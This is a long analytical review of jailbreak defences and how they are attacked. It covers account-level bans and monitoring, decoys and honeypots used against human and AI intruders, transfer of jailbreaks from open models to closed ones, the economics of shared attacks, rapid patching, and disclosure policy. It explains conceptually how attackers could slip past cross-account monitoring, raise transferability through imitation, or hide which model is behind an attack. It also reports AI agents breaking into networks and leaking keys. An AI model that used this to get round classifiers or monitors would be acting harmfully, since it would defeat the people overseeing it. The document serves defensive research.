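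A ban rule can block honest users, because some trigger more flags than others. A virologist might reach 20 in a week of legitimate work. For this reason, Anthropic lets some vetted customers work without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. A rule that counts flags per account is also a behavioural defence, since it depends on attackers keeping the same account. Monitoring across accounts depends less on this, because the queries of a single search may resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. But an attacker who knew about the monitoring could try to make the queries look unrelated, and the institute's tests didn't cover this.

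Searching for a jailbreak triggers many flags, but using a finished one triggers few, because it is designed to avoid them. Anthropic expects that an amateur making a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Someone with a working jailbreak could send that many without the number drawing attention. To catch that person, the developer would have to notice the search while it was running, or recheck saved conversations with slower and better classifiers.

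Anthropic had planned to reread old conversations, which it calls offline monitoring. The company said in its February 2026 risk report that it had "de-emphasized" the measure because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority. That same month, UK AISI urged developers to look beyond single exchanges. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a company can ban accounts for repeated flags without rereading old conversations. By mid-2026, Anthropic was again listing offline monitoring among the layers around Fable 5's classifiers, in an account mainly about cyberattacks.

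Anthropic already judges conduct in other parts of its work. It uses classifier flags to help decide when to act against users, and its September 2026 threat report describes what numbered groups of abusers did over time (Anthropic, 2026). This work depends on records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled the biological classifiers for contractors and also stopped the system from logging flags. Nobody had jailbroken anything, but without logged flags, reviewers had to go back to the raw transcripts to look for misuse.

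The search exposed a fragile assumption, that a classifier which survives thousands of hours of human effort will survive any affordable number of attempts. It didn't show that the whole safeguard fails, because the test, like the public demo, left out account-level bans and monitoring. For the same reason, the case for judging an account's conduct rests more on a plausible argument than on results. The obvious experiment is to run the same search from ordinary accounts, with bans and monitoring in force, and count how many accounts it uses up before it succeeds or fails.

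## Decoys designed for human intruders facing AI intruders

Network defenders have set traps for human intruders for decades, and in 2026 several research groups tried such traps on AI agents. These experiments are the closest test of whether defences that exploit human bias still work against automated attackers. They involved break-ins, where an intruder tries to steal data or take over computers, rather than jailbreaks.

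Some of this evidence applies to jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker, like an intruder, chooses among options without knowing which will work, learns from the responses and can make predictable mistakes. But a network has many places to look, so a defender can hide the real targets among fakes, while a jailbreaker usually faces a single model. Ordinary employees also have no reason to open a fake server, so anyone who does is a suspect. A chatbot's operator has no signal that clear, because honest people often ask alarming questions.

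### Fifty real computers and fifty fakes

In the Tularosa study, professional red-teamers, whom companies pay to break into their networks as a test, spent a day attacking a simulated company. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 of the 139 people who took part. Everyone faced 50 real computers. About half the participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans as real computers would but which no attack could break into. Separately, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. This produced four groups:

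| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts from one well-known attack on real computers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants reported significantly fewer successes when there were decoys (p = 0.011). The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's own average.

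The evidence that a warning alone slows people down is weaker. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim their first attack at a real computer, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned participants, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). When decoys were present, warned participants touched one after 12 minutes instead of 21 and aimed at twice as many. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were looking for the deception, and one participant wrote of having wasted a lot of time on it.

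People who faced decoys without a warning received 3,015 failure messages from the well-known attack, nearly three times as many as any other group. The researchers suggest that they kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools.

Much of this doesn't require human weakness. In the groups with decoys, half the computers were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a particular computer named a decoy, about what random choice would produce. An attacker who played the best response but couldn't tell decoys from real computers would also waste effort, as in the simulated decoy game. Even the false warning could mislead a rational attacker, since someone who believes it has good reason to check for decoys. Only the endless retrying looks distinctly human, and a program that lost track of its earlier failures could make the same error.

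### Traps for particular biases

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targeted specific biases. In three rounds, 61 people who had passed a skills test each spent two days attacking a simulated small business. Its network had 38 virtual computers, 13 of which formed the only complete route to the best-protected data. The researchers planted what they call triggers along that route.

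One trigger used loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, to tempt attackers into a fast but risky option. Fake accounts with administrator-like names exploited base-rate neglect, the tendency to trust a striking detail and ignore how often such details mislead. Other triggers exploited confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that fits one's beliefs, and the reluctance to abandon something after putting effort into it.

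Participants who met the triggers got less far into the network than the 20 who didn't, though this result only just reaches significance (p = 0.0495). They also sent a smaller share of their commands to computers on the true route (p = 0.003) and set off more alerts. The team ran sessions with triggers in summer 2024, without them that November and December, and with them again in early 2025, and made engineering improvements along the way. Something other than the triggers may therefore explain part of the difference. A fake account also takes up the time of anyone who tries it, whether or not they are biased.

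Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, looked for loss aversion in the notes that 17 testers kept during a similar two-day exercise. They counted the steps each tester took to keep their access, reasoning that loss-averse testers would take more. Testers who described themselves as risk-takers tended to take fewer (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). With so few testers, this could be chance, and protecting access is also good practice for any intruder, loss-averse or not.

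Another bias, representativeness, leads people to judge how likely something is by how well it matches the evidence they have, even when they have little. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, tested it in hacking contests in Bangkok and Turin. They designed two challenges, each with a normal and a misleading version, and 35 to 37 people tried each version. In one challenge, half the entries in a log mentioned a page with no weakness, and a tenth mentioned the vulnerable page. The control group saw no log.

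Only one of the two challenges significantly diverted people. In that challenge, those with the misleading evidence spent 31 seconds on harmless pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for the control group (p = 0.016). The extra 21 seconds matter little in a contest that lasted about two hours. Trying the page that the log mentions most is also reasonable when there is no other information, so it need not reflect a bias. There is good evidence that decoys hinder people, but much less that they do so by exploiting particular biases.

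### Models that name a trap and attack it

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, tested 21 AI models on a task that 47 people had done in an earlier study. The models read 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file lists and server logs, and marked the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps.

The models marked 78.5% of the traps for attack, while people marked 37%. The lowest rate for any model was 61%. The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% against 44%. The models apparently marked much more of everything, and they marked traps about as often as real weaknesses, while people slightly preferred the real weaknesses.

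When models described something as looking like a trap, they still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion about 98% of the time and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion about 10% of the time and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, how often a model recognised traps had almost no relationship with how often it avoided them.

This looks irrational but may not be. Let p be the probability that a target is real, V its value to the attacker and C the cost of touching a trap. Attacking pays when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, or

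p > C / (V + C)

Someone who risks arrest has a large C. If C is nine times V, they should attack only when they are at least 90% sure that the target is real. An attacker whose C is zero should attack anything that might be real, even if it looks like an obvious trap. Marking a line on a questionnaire carries no risk of capture. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, so the test can't show what an agent does during a real intrusion.

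The same reasoning explains why decoys drew people, but not models, away from real weaknesses. When a snapshot contained decoys, people were about 22% less likely to go for a real weakness, while the models showed no significant change. A person with limited time who chases a fake may miss the real weakness, but a program can attack both. Prinos and colleagues conclude that decoys are still useful for detecting AI intruders but that defenders shouldn't rely on them to lead intruders away.

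Live tests give a more complicated picture. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran ten models in a real cloud environment and tested the effect of warning them about possible deception. According to hrbrmstr, the warning sharply reduced the agents' success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. If that holds up, a vague warning affects AI agents at least as much as it affected the people in the Tularosa study, although agents feel no frustration or embarrassment.

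### Keeping agents away from the real target

Fixed decoys don't distract recent models for long. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tried six kinds of fixed lure on six models and found that on average the lures influenced fewer than a fifth of the agents' steps. They think the agents notice inconsistencies while exploring and then return to the real target.

AgentSnare generates its fake system while the attacking agent explores it. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes the contents. A second program checks them against everything the agent has already seen, then saves them so that the file is the same next time. The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks, keeping the fakes that prolonged the attacker's exploration the most.

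The tests paired each of four attacking models with each of 15 web applications, with three attempts per pairing. No agent exploited a real target. About half of the agents' actions targeted the decoy, and 89.5% of their reports of success rested on fake evidence. Some defences against automated jailbreaking similarly feed the attacker false successes. But the agents could still reach the real application, so the protection lasts only as long as the decoy diverts them.

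A similar system was much less effective. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, placed a fake page beside a vulnerable one and adapted its responses to lead the agent into handing over its API key, the secret code that gives it access to its language model. They tested eight attack agents, each with two models, three times per model. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap.

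The trap obtained a key in nine runs, all involving the same two agents. In those agents, a small DeepSeek model disclosed the key in all six of its runs and a larger one in three of six. One of the two agents disclosed keys despite explicit instructions to check responses for malicious content. Claude models, running in other agents, recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Recognition therefore did change behaviour here, perhaps because disclosing a key has real consequences.

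*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies less on what the agent prefers. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts its weak spots and plans fake pages and credentials. If a visitor interacts with a fake page or credential, or attacks a predicted weak spot, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. An attack may then succeed on the copy without reaching anything of value.

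| Attacker and tasks | Real targets broken without deception | With deception | Broken only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The zeros apply only to ARTEX, an open-source attack system that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Nine of its first 40 tasks had no valid run with deception. On the 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without deception and had a valid run with deception, the true rate of break-ins with deception could still be as high as 11.6%. In a version with extra rules, the defending Opus 4.8 also added new lures during the attack. The attacking Opus 4.8's successes fell further, from five to one, but a difference that small could be chance.

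It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from deception. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the attacker revealed itself by attacking a predicted weak spot, and in the other 23 by touching a fake. More than half the detections therefore depended on predicting correctly where the application was weak, rather than on fooling the attacker. Roh and colleagues also didn't compare the router with simply blocking the same visitors.

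The router does rely on attackers keeping the same identity. Each attacker in the tests had its own connection, so the router never had to tell them apart. The router would treat an agent that changed its identity as a new visitor. A rule that counts flags per account has the same weakness.

### Fixing the weakness or baiting it

The small study *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) separates the effect of deception from that of ordinary repair. It used a mock records service with a deliberate flaw, a debugging page that revealed the real access key. In a first trial, an agent ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. The agent had no reason to explore the decoys because the real leak already gave it what it needed.

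Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the agent exported the records every time. It never did when the debugging page was removed or when a fake key replaced the real one. In 19 of the 20 fake-key sessions, the agent used the key and the system cut off its access. Removing the weakness therefore explained all the measured prevention, and the fake key added a way to identify the attacker.

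The agent in these sessions was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and it had instructions on where to look. Twenty sessions without an export are also compatible with a true export rate of up to 16%. The finding doesn't contradict the router study, because a defender can repair only the flaws it has found, and Roh and colleagues were trying to protect applications whose flaws the defender didn't yet know.

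In a separate trial, an authorized AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key that seemed to have leaked, and lost its access. The assumption that only intruders touch decoys becomes less safe when companies let AI agents work on their networks. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment.

### What an instruction can undo

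People and AI agents fall for decoys for different reasons. People get tired and frustrated, dislike abandoning work they have invested in, and have limited time. An agent has none of these feelings, but it has to infer a system's state from the text the system returns, which a defender controls. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes defences that exploit models' biases, their memory limits and the way they split text into tokens, including traps that keep an agent in a loop.

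A change in instructions can make an AI agent much better at recognising honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract intruders. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of an AI tester that differed only in whether their instructions included clues for recognising honeypots. Over 1,544 reports from three models, the tester correctly identified 19% of honeypots without the clues and 97% with them. For decoys imitating industrial equipment, the share rose from 11% to 97%. The tester mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both versions collected nearly the same evidence, but without the clues the models rarely interpreted it as a sign of deception.

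The clues described known flaws in widely used open-source honeypots, which were also the kind tested. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could spot a decoy built for one network. Defenders can also repair the flaws, but many are slow to do so, while an attacker can add the clues to an agent's instructions in seconds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey in which 27% of the honeypots had not been updated for 31 months.

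General advice seems to help less. Roh and colleagues told their attackers in every condition to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those reports, it called some other item a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers differed in several ways, but a better model may avoid decoys that a weaker one accepts despite a general warning.

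An agent can also be too suspicious. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes agents that use signs of deception to decide whether a computer is worth further effort. A defender can exploit this by making real targets look fake. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit planted a false security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Across four models, runs that reached any objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. In terms of the formula, the report lowered the agents' estimate of p for real targets. Instructing an agent to avoid decoys could make this trick work even better. To avoid both kinds of error, an agent has to tell real targets from fake ones, and checking takes time.

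Tracebit combined the false report with eight other techniques and ran seven models, for up to two hours each. Without the techniques, 70 of 71 runs reached an objective, and with them only 13 of 70 did. OpenAI's Astra accounted for eight of those 13 successes, in 10 runs. The techniques slowed it from an average of 9 minutes to 81, which would give a defender time to respond. Tracebit sells this kind of defence, so it has an interest in good results, but it reports that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its findings to end up in the data that companies use to train new models.

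Horizon3.ai's questionnaire showed no such advantage for more capable models. The live results are probably the better guide, because an agent that chases decoys in a live test loses time, money and sometimes its access. Newer models could still come to ignore fixed decoys without any special instruction.

Safety training gives AI intruders another weakness. Tracebit had earlier hidden text in decoys to prompt the attacking model to refuse to continue. SecurityBrief UK reports that in 152 runs with five models, this cut complete takeovers from 36% to 1%. The method can work only on a model that still refuses some requests, and attackers can retrain an open model not to refuse.

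Software updates can't remove biases such as loss aversion from people, but an individual intruder can learn to recognise deception. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) presents a game model in which the defender's advantage fades as the attacker does so. The next human intruder may have to learn the same lesson from the beginning, while someone who runs AI agents can write it into the agents' instructions once and use it in every later attack. Defenders can therefore probably exploit biases for longer in humans than in AI agents, although the experiments so far suggest that exploiting human biases gains rather little.

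Decoys that an intruder can't distinguish from real systems with reasonable effort should last the longest, because they don't rely on the intruder making a mistake. They are also the hardest to build, since an AI agent can compare far more details than a person would have the patience to check.

### Recognising an agent by its habits

Some of a model's habits persist even when it is instructed to hide them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind an attack from its behaviour on a decoy. Their decoys require the agent to do something revealing to reach its goal. For example, a fake control system demands a written explanation of a change before releasing any credentials. Models word and organise such explanations differently, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models.

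The decoys also ask for the model's name as if this were a normal step in connecting. The method relied on the stated name where it seemed valid and on the writing style otherwise. It picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. The researchers could also identify the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, from measurements such as how long it waits before cancelling a slow command. They picked the right harness out of four 92% of the time.

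Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to give false names. This made the stated names unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. An agent can easily lie about its name when told to, but its writing style is harder to change, and it has to write something to get the credentials.

The method compares each attacker with known models, so it would need new samples whenever attackers adopted a new model. An attacker could also presumably hide the agent's model by having a second model rewrite everything the agent sends. Until attackers do that, a defender who knows the model could choose decoys that have worked on it before, and connect attacks that come from different addresses but use the same software.

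## What happens when an attack is shared

Someone who could never find a jailbreak can still paste in one that an expert found. In quantal response terms, copying lets a person with a low λ make the move that an attacker with a high λ would choose. It also adds an option they might never have thought of. A safeguard that holds because most attackers are unskilled therefore depends on the skilled ones not sharing their attacks.

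Someone who finds a jailbreak can share the finished attack or a tool that searches for attacks. A finished attack is text that almost anyone can use until the developer blocks it. A search tool takes more skill to use and often requires a model's weights, but its owner can run it again after every patch to search for new attacks.

Attackers can also develop an attack on an open model and transfer it to a closed one. Batch-level monitoring can catch someone who sends hundreds of thousands of queries to a company's model, but it doesn't cover queries to a model that attackers have downloaded and run on their own computers.

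### An old jailbreak on a new model

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak needed no changes and succeeded 100% of the time.

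Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across the domains. The copied jailbreak took only about 15 minutes and needed just an ordinary user message, while the other two also needed access to settings meant for software developers.

Struppek and colleagues describe these as the success rates of low-skill attackers. The testers were professionals, so this is a judgment about how much skill the attacks need, not a measurement of what beginners achieve. The judgment seems reasonable, because few attacks can be easier than copying text from social media. The researchers' post doesn't give the number of requests.

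Someone who copies a shared jailbreak also gets nearly all of the model's capabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept almost all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports the same for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, although most of the 28 jailbreaks in that study do not get past current production classifiers.

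DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but it can't patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with such a copy and some technical skill can retrain it not to refuse, so a jailbreak only saves them work, but it makes more difference to people who can't retrain the model.

A new version of a model can also fix some jailbreaks and leave others. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many for Grok 4.5, or more.

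### From small open models to closed ones

In September 2026, Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor and head of the security company Gray Swan AI, gave CyberScoop an interview about how such attacks work. The summary of the interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It doesn't name the research, but the description fits the 2023 GCG experiments, which Fredrikson co-authored.

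In those experiments, the researchers built suffixes using open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, then tried several with each request to a closed model. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2, 47.9% to Claude 1 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

Later research found transfer less reliable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes built using those same models.

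Three papers from 2026 show how much the result of sharing an attack depends on the attack and the target. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* compares GCG with a newer method that trains a language model to attack. *JailBound* covers prompts transferred from a 14-billion-parameter model, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* covers an attack hidden in an image.

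| Attack | Developed on | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% |
| GCG | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% |
| Trained attacker | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| Trained attacker | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% |
| Image attack | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
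| Image attack | Qwen2-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |

The image attack did only slightly better than asking directly on GPT-5, and it did worse on Claude. But one failed transfer is poor evidence that a model is safe. In the first four rows, GCG and the trained attacker used the same small model and the same requests, yet GCG's attacks almost never transferred, while the trained attacker's usually did. The three papers used different requests and judges, so their rates aren't comparable.

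Optimising prompts more aggressively can reduce transfer. JailBound's most aggressively optimised prompts succeeded on 13.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.5, while a less optimised set succeeded on 21.3%. Model size may matter too. The image attack's developers attribute its failure to the gap between their small model and the much larger targets. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) similarly reports that attacks found on weaker open models often failed on the largest one tested.

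Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a more general explanation. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, with ten answers to each, and defined a jailbreak's strength as the average harm score of its answers. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others each model represented as most similar to each one. If G and G′ are the two resulting sets of pairs, the similarity of the models is

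|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is 1 if the models agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on none. For the most similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it worked on the other. For less similar models, it was sometimes a good guide and sometimes not. This measures how predictable transfer is, rather than how often it happens.

An attacker can also make a model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. Refusing harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the imitator is trained only on answers to harmless ones. Imitation may also help explain GCG's early success against GPT-3.5, since Vicuna, one of the open models used to develop the attack, was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

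Keeping weights secret therefore makes an attack less certain to work but doesn't make it impossible. An attacker who can't predict which attacks will transfer has to try several on the closed model, and those attempts can set off flags even though the search didn't.

### How many copiers it takes

The two-route game shows how sharing can turn a sensible defence into a bad one. The tuned guard stood at route A 78% of the time, which cost the defender 3.59 against attackers with λ = 0.1 and 4.68 against a best responder. Suppose that a share s of attackers now hold the best response because somebody published it. The average loss is

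3.59(1 − s) + 4.68s

The minimax split always loses 3.75, so the tuned guard becomes the worse choice once s passes about 14%, even if most attackers are no more skilled than before.

A defender who notices the change can retune. The table shows the best position for the guard at each s, assuming that the informed attackers also see it and respond to it:

| Share with the best response | Loss if the guard stays at 0.78 | Best probability of guarding A | Loss after retuning |
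|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.59 | 0.78 | 3.59 |
| 10% | 3.70 | 0.73 | 3.69 |
| 14% | 3.75 | 0.70 | 3.71 |
| 25% | 3.86 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 4.14 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

At 25% and above, the defender can do no better than the minimax split. Retuning limits the damage only if the defender knows s, and s can jump overnight when someone posts an attack.

Copiers also differ from true best responders in that someone who copied "take route B" may keep taking it after the guard has moved, which helps the defender. If half of all attackers did so, the defender could cut the loss to about 3.43 by guarding A only 30% of the time. But route A would then be worth 7 to anyone who noticed how rarely it was guarded. A defender who reacts only to the published attack is again relying on attackers' habits. The danger is smaller for a developer that can block a known jailbreak without weakening its other filters.

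### Dividing the cost of a search

A search costs the same however many people use the result. Let F be the cost of the search, r the number of new users a day, T the number of days before the developer blocks the attack, and c what each user spends on their own queries. The average cost per user is

F / (rT) + c

Davies and colleagues spent $330 on their search against Constitutional Classifiers. If 100 people a day copied the resulting attack, the search would cost $3.30 per user if the developer blocked the attack after one day and 11 cents if blocking it took 30 days. Users with different aims can share one search, because Davies and colleagues found that optimising an attack on a single harmful question can make it work on others.

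FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one limited to cyberattacks cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, and it estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for them with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Sharing the jailbreak would spread that cost. If 100 new people used it each day, a $14,000 search would cost $140 per user after one day and $4.67 after 30 days.

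The prices of these searches leave out work that others had already done and shared. FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, and some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums and code sites in about 15 minutes. The prices are also for an attacker who makes little effort. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models.

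The finder of a public attack pays for the whole search unless they sell the result, and people who copy it pay nothing towards the search, so the average cost per user isn't what people pay. Faster patching therefore helps mainly by shutting out latecomers. At 100 new users a day, an attack that lasts 90 hours reaches 375 people, while one that lasts 16 hours reaches about 67. That is a large improvement if each use does a little harm, but much less reassuring if a single user could do a great deal.

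Sharing also makes an attack easier to detect. Suppose each query has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the attack to the developer. Someone who keeps the attack private and sends 50 queries has about a 5% chance of exposing it. If 1,000 people send 50 queries each, exposure is practically certain. An attacker with a serious aim may therefore prefer to do the whole search alone and keep the attack private so that it lasts longer. Developers may learn little about these private attacks from the jailbreaks they find on public forums.

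### Patching from one example

Developers can also copy a shared attack to improve their defences. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can learn from a single successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, and the researchers used these to retrain an input classifier. They set its threshold so that it refused no more ordinary requests than before.

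Training the classifier on variations of the observed attacks cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold, averaged over three target models. For altered versions that the classifier had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. When the researchers trained only on the observed examples, about 12% of attacks in the two groups combined still worked, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variations. Simple text-matching rules also did well on the original strategies but much worse on altered versions, much like the 2023 patch that typos defeated in tests by Shen and colleagues.

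The altered attacks were chosen in advance, so nobody tried to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might find ways around it. They also assume the developer can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they warn that rapid response may not be enough where one harmful answer can do serious damage.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a small classifier that screens messages to its customers' models. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

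Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data. Some of the threats were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. Response time is measured only from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so an attack may have been in use for much longer. Two of the authors work for Sangfor.

One of the jailbreak techniques disguised requests in mathematical notation. After the update, the classifier's score for this technique rose from 58 to 97 out of 100 on a test set drawn from real traffic. The score penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. On a published attack of the same type that the classifier had never trained on, its score rose from 71 to 92, so the update seems to have covered more than exact copies.

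Other systems learn from attacks before those attacks appear in their own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new jailbreak papers and datasets, such as every week or month, and adds what it finds to its records. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continually against an evolving automated attacker. The classifier caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, though benchmark scores don't show how well it would work against someone adapting to it.

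### Whether to publish

One argument for publishing attacks is that defenders use them. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from research papers, security forums and customers, so they would learn about an attack later if nobody published it. Ming and colleagues also complain that few papers on new attacks release test data, which makes it hard to check whether a defence works. They released nine test sets themselves.

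Panfilov and colleagues released the attack algorithms their AI agents wrote. In their updated results, the best of these got past OpenAI's open safety classifier on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. They argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. They also expect little serious misuse, because the algorithms need a model's gradients and are not a dramatic advance.

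That argument is convincing for skilled attackers, who often find the same attacks independently. It is weaker for everyone else, because a person who could never have found an attack gains a great deal from its publication. This risk worried Creo and colleagues. Releasing a tool carries its own risk, since the agents did far better when they could build on a library of earlier methods, and each release adds to that library.

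Publishing a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed either. The jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 was already public, and it still worked on the next model. Copying it took 15 minutes, while even Sangfor's fast system needs most of a day.

UK AISI published the findings of its search against Constitutional Classifiers but not the attack itself. Even an expert with the institute's help took weeks to reproduce it, so withholding the details probably delays others. Withholding them also makes it harder for smaller developers to test their own models against the attack.

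Bug bounties give finders a reason to report an attack privately. To match Anthropic's top bounty of $45,000, someone selling a universal jailbreak for $50 a copy would need 900 buyers, any of whom could pass it on for free. Fast patching makes the bounty more attractive because it leaves sellers less time to find buyers. Prize contests work in a similar way, and CyberScoop reports that more than 15,000 people have taken part in Gray Swan's. Peng and colleagues recommend bounties, but they didn't measure how many attacks bounties keep from spreading.

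FAR.AI's policy is to report a weakness to the developer when a patch is possible, and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely so that companies and policymakers can take them into account. Delaying disclosure can't repair copies of an open model that are already in use, but that doesn't make it necessary to publish the attack itself. Struppek and colleagues gave the success rates and only outlined the attacks, which is enough to warn a company considering building on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that it will need its own safeguards.
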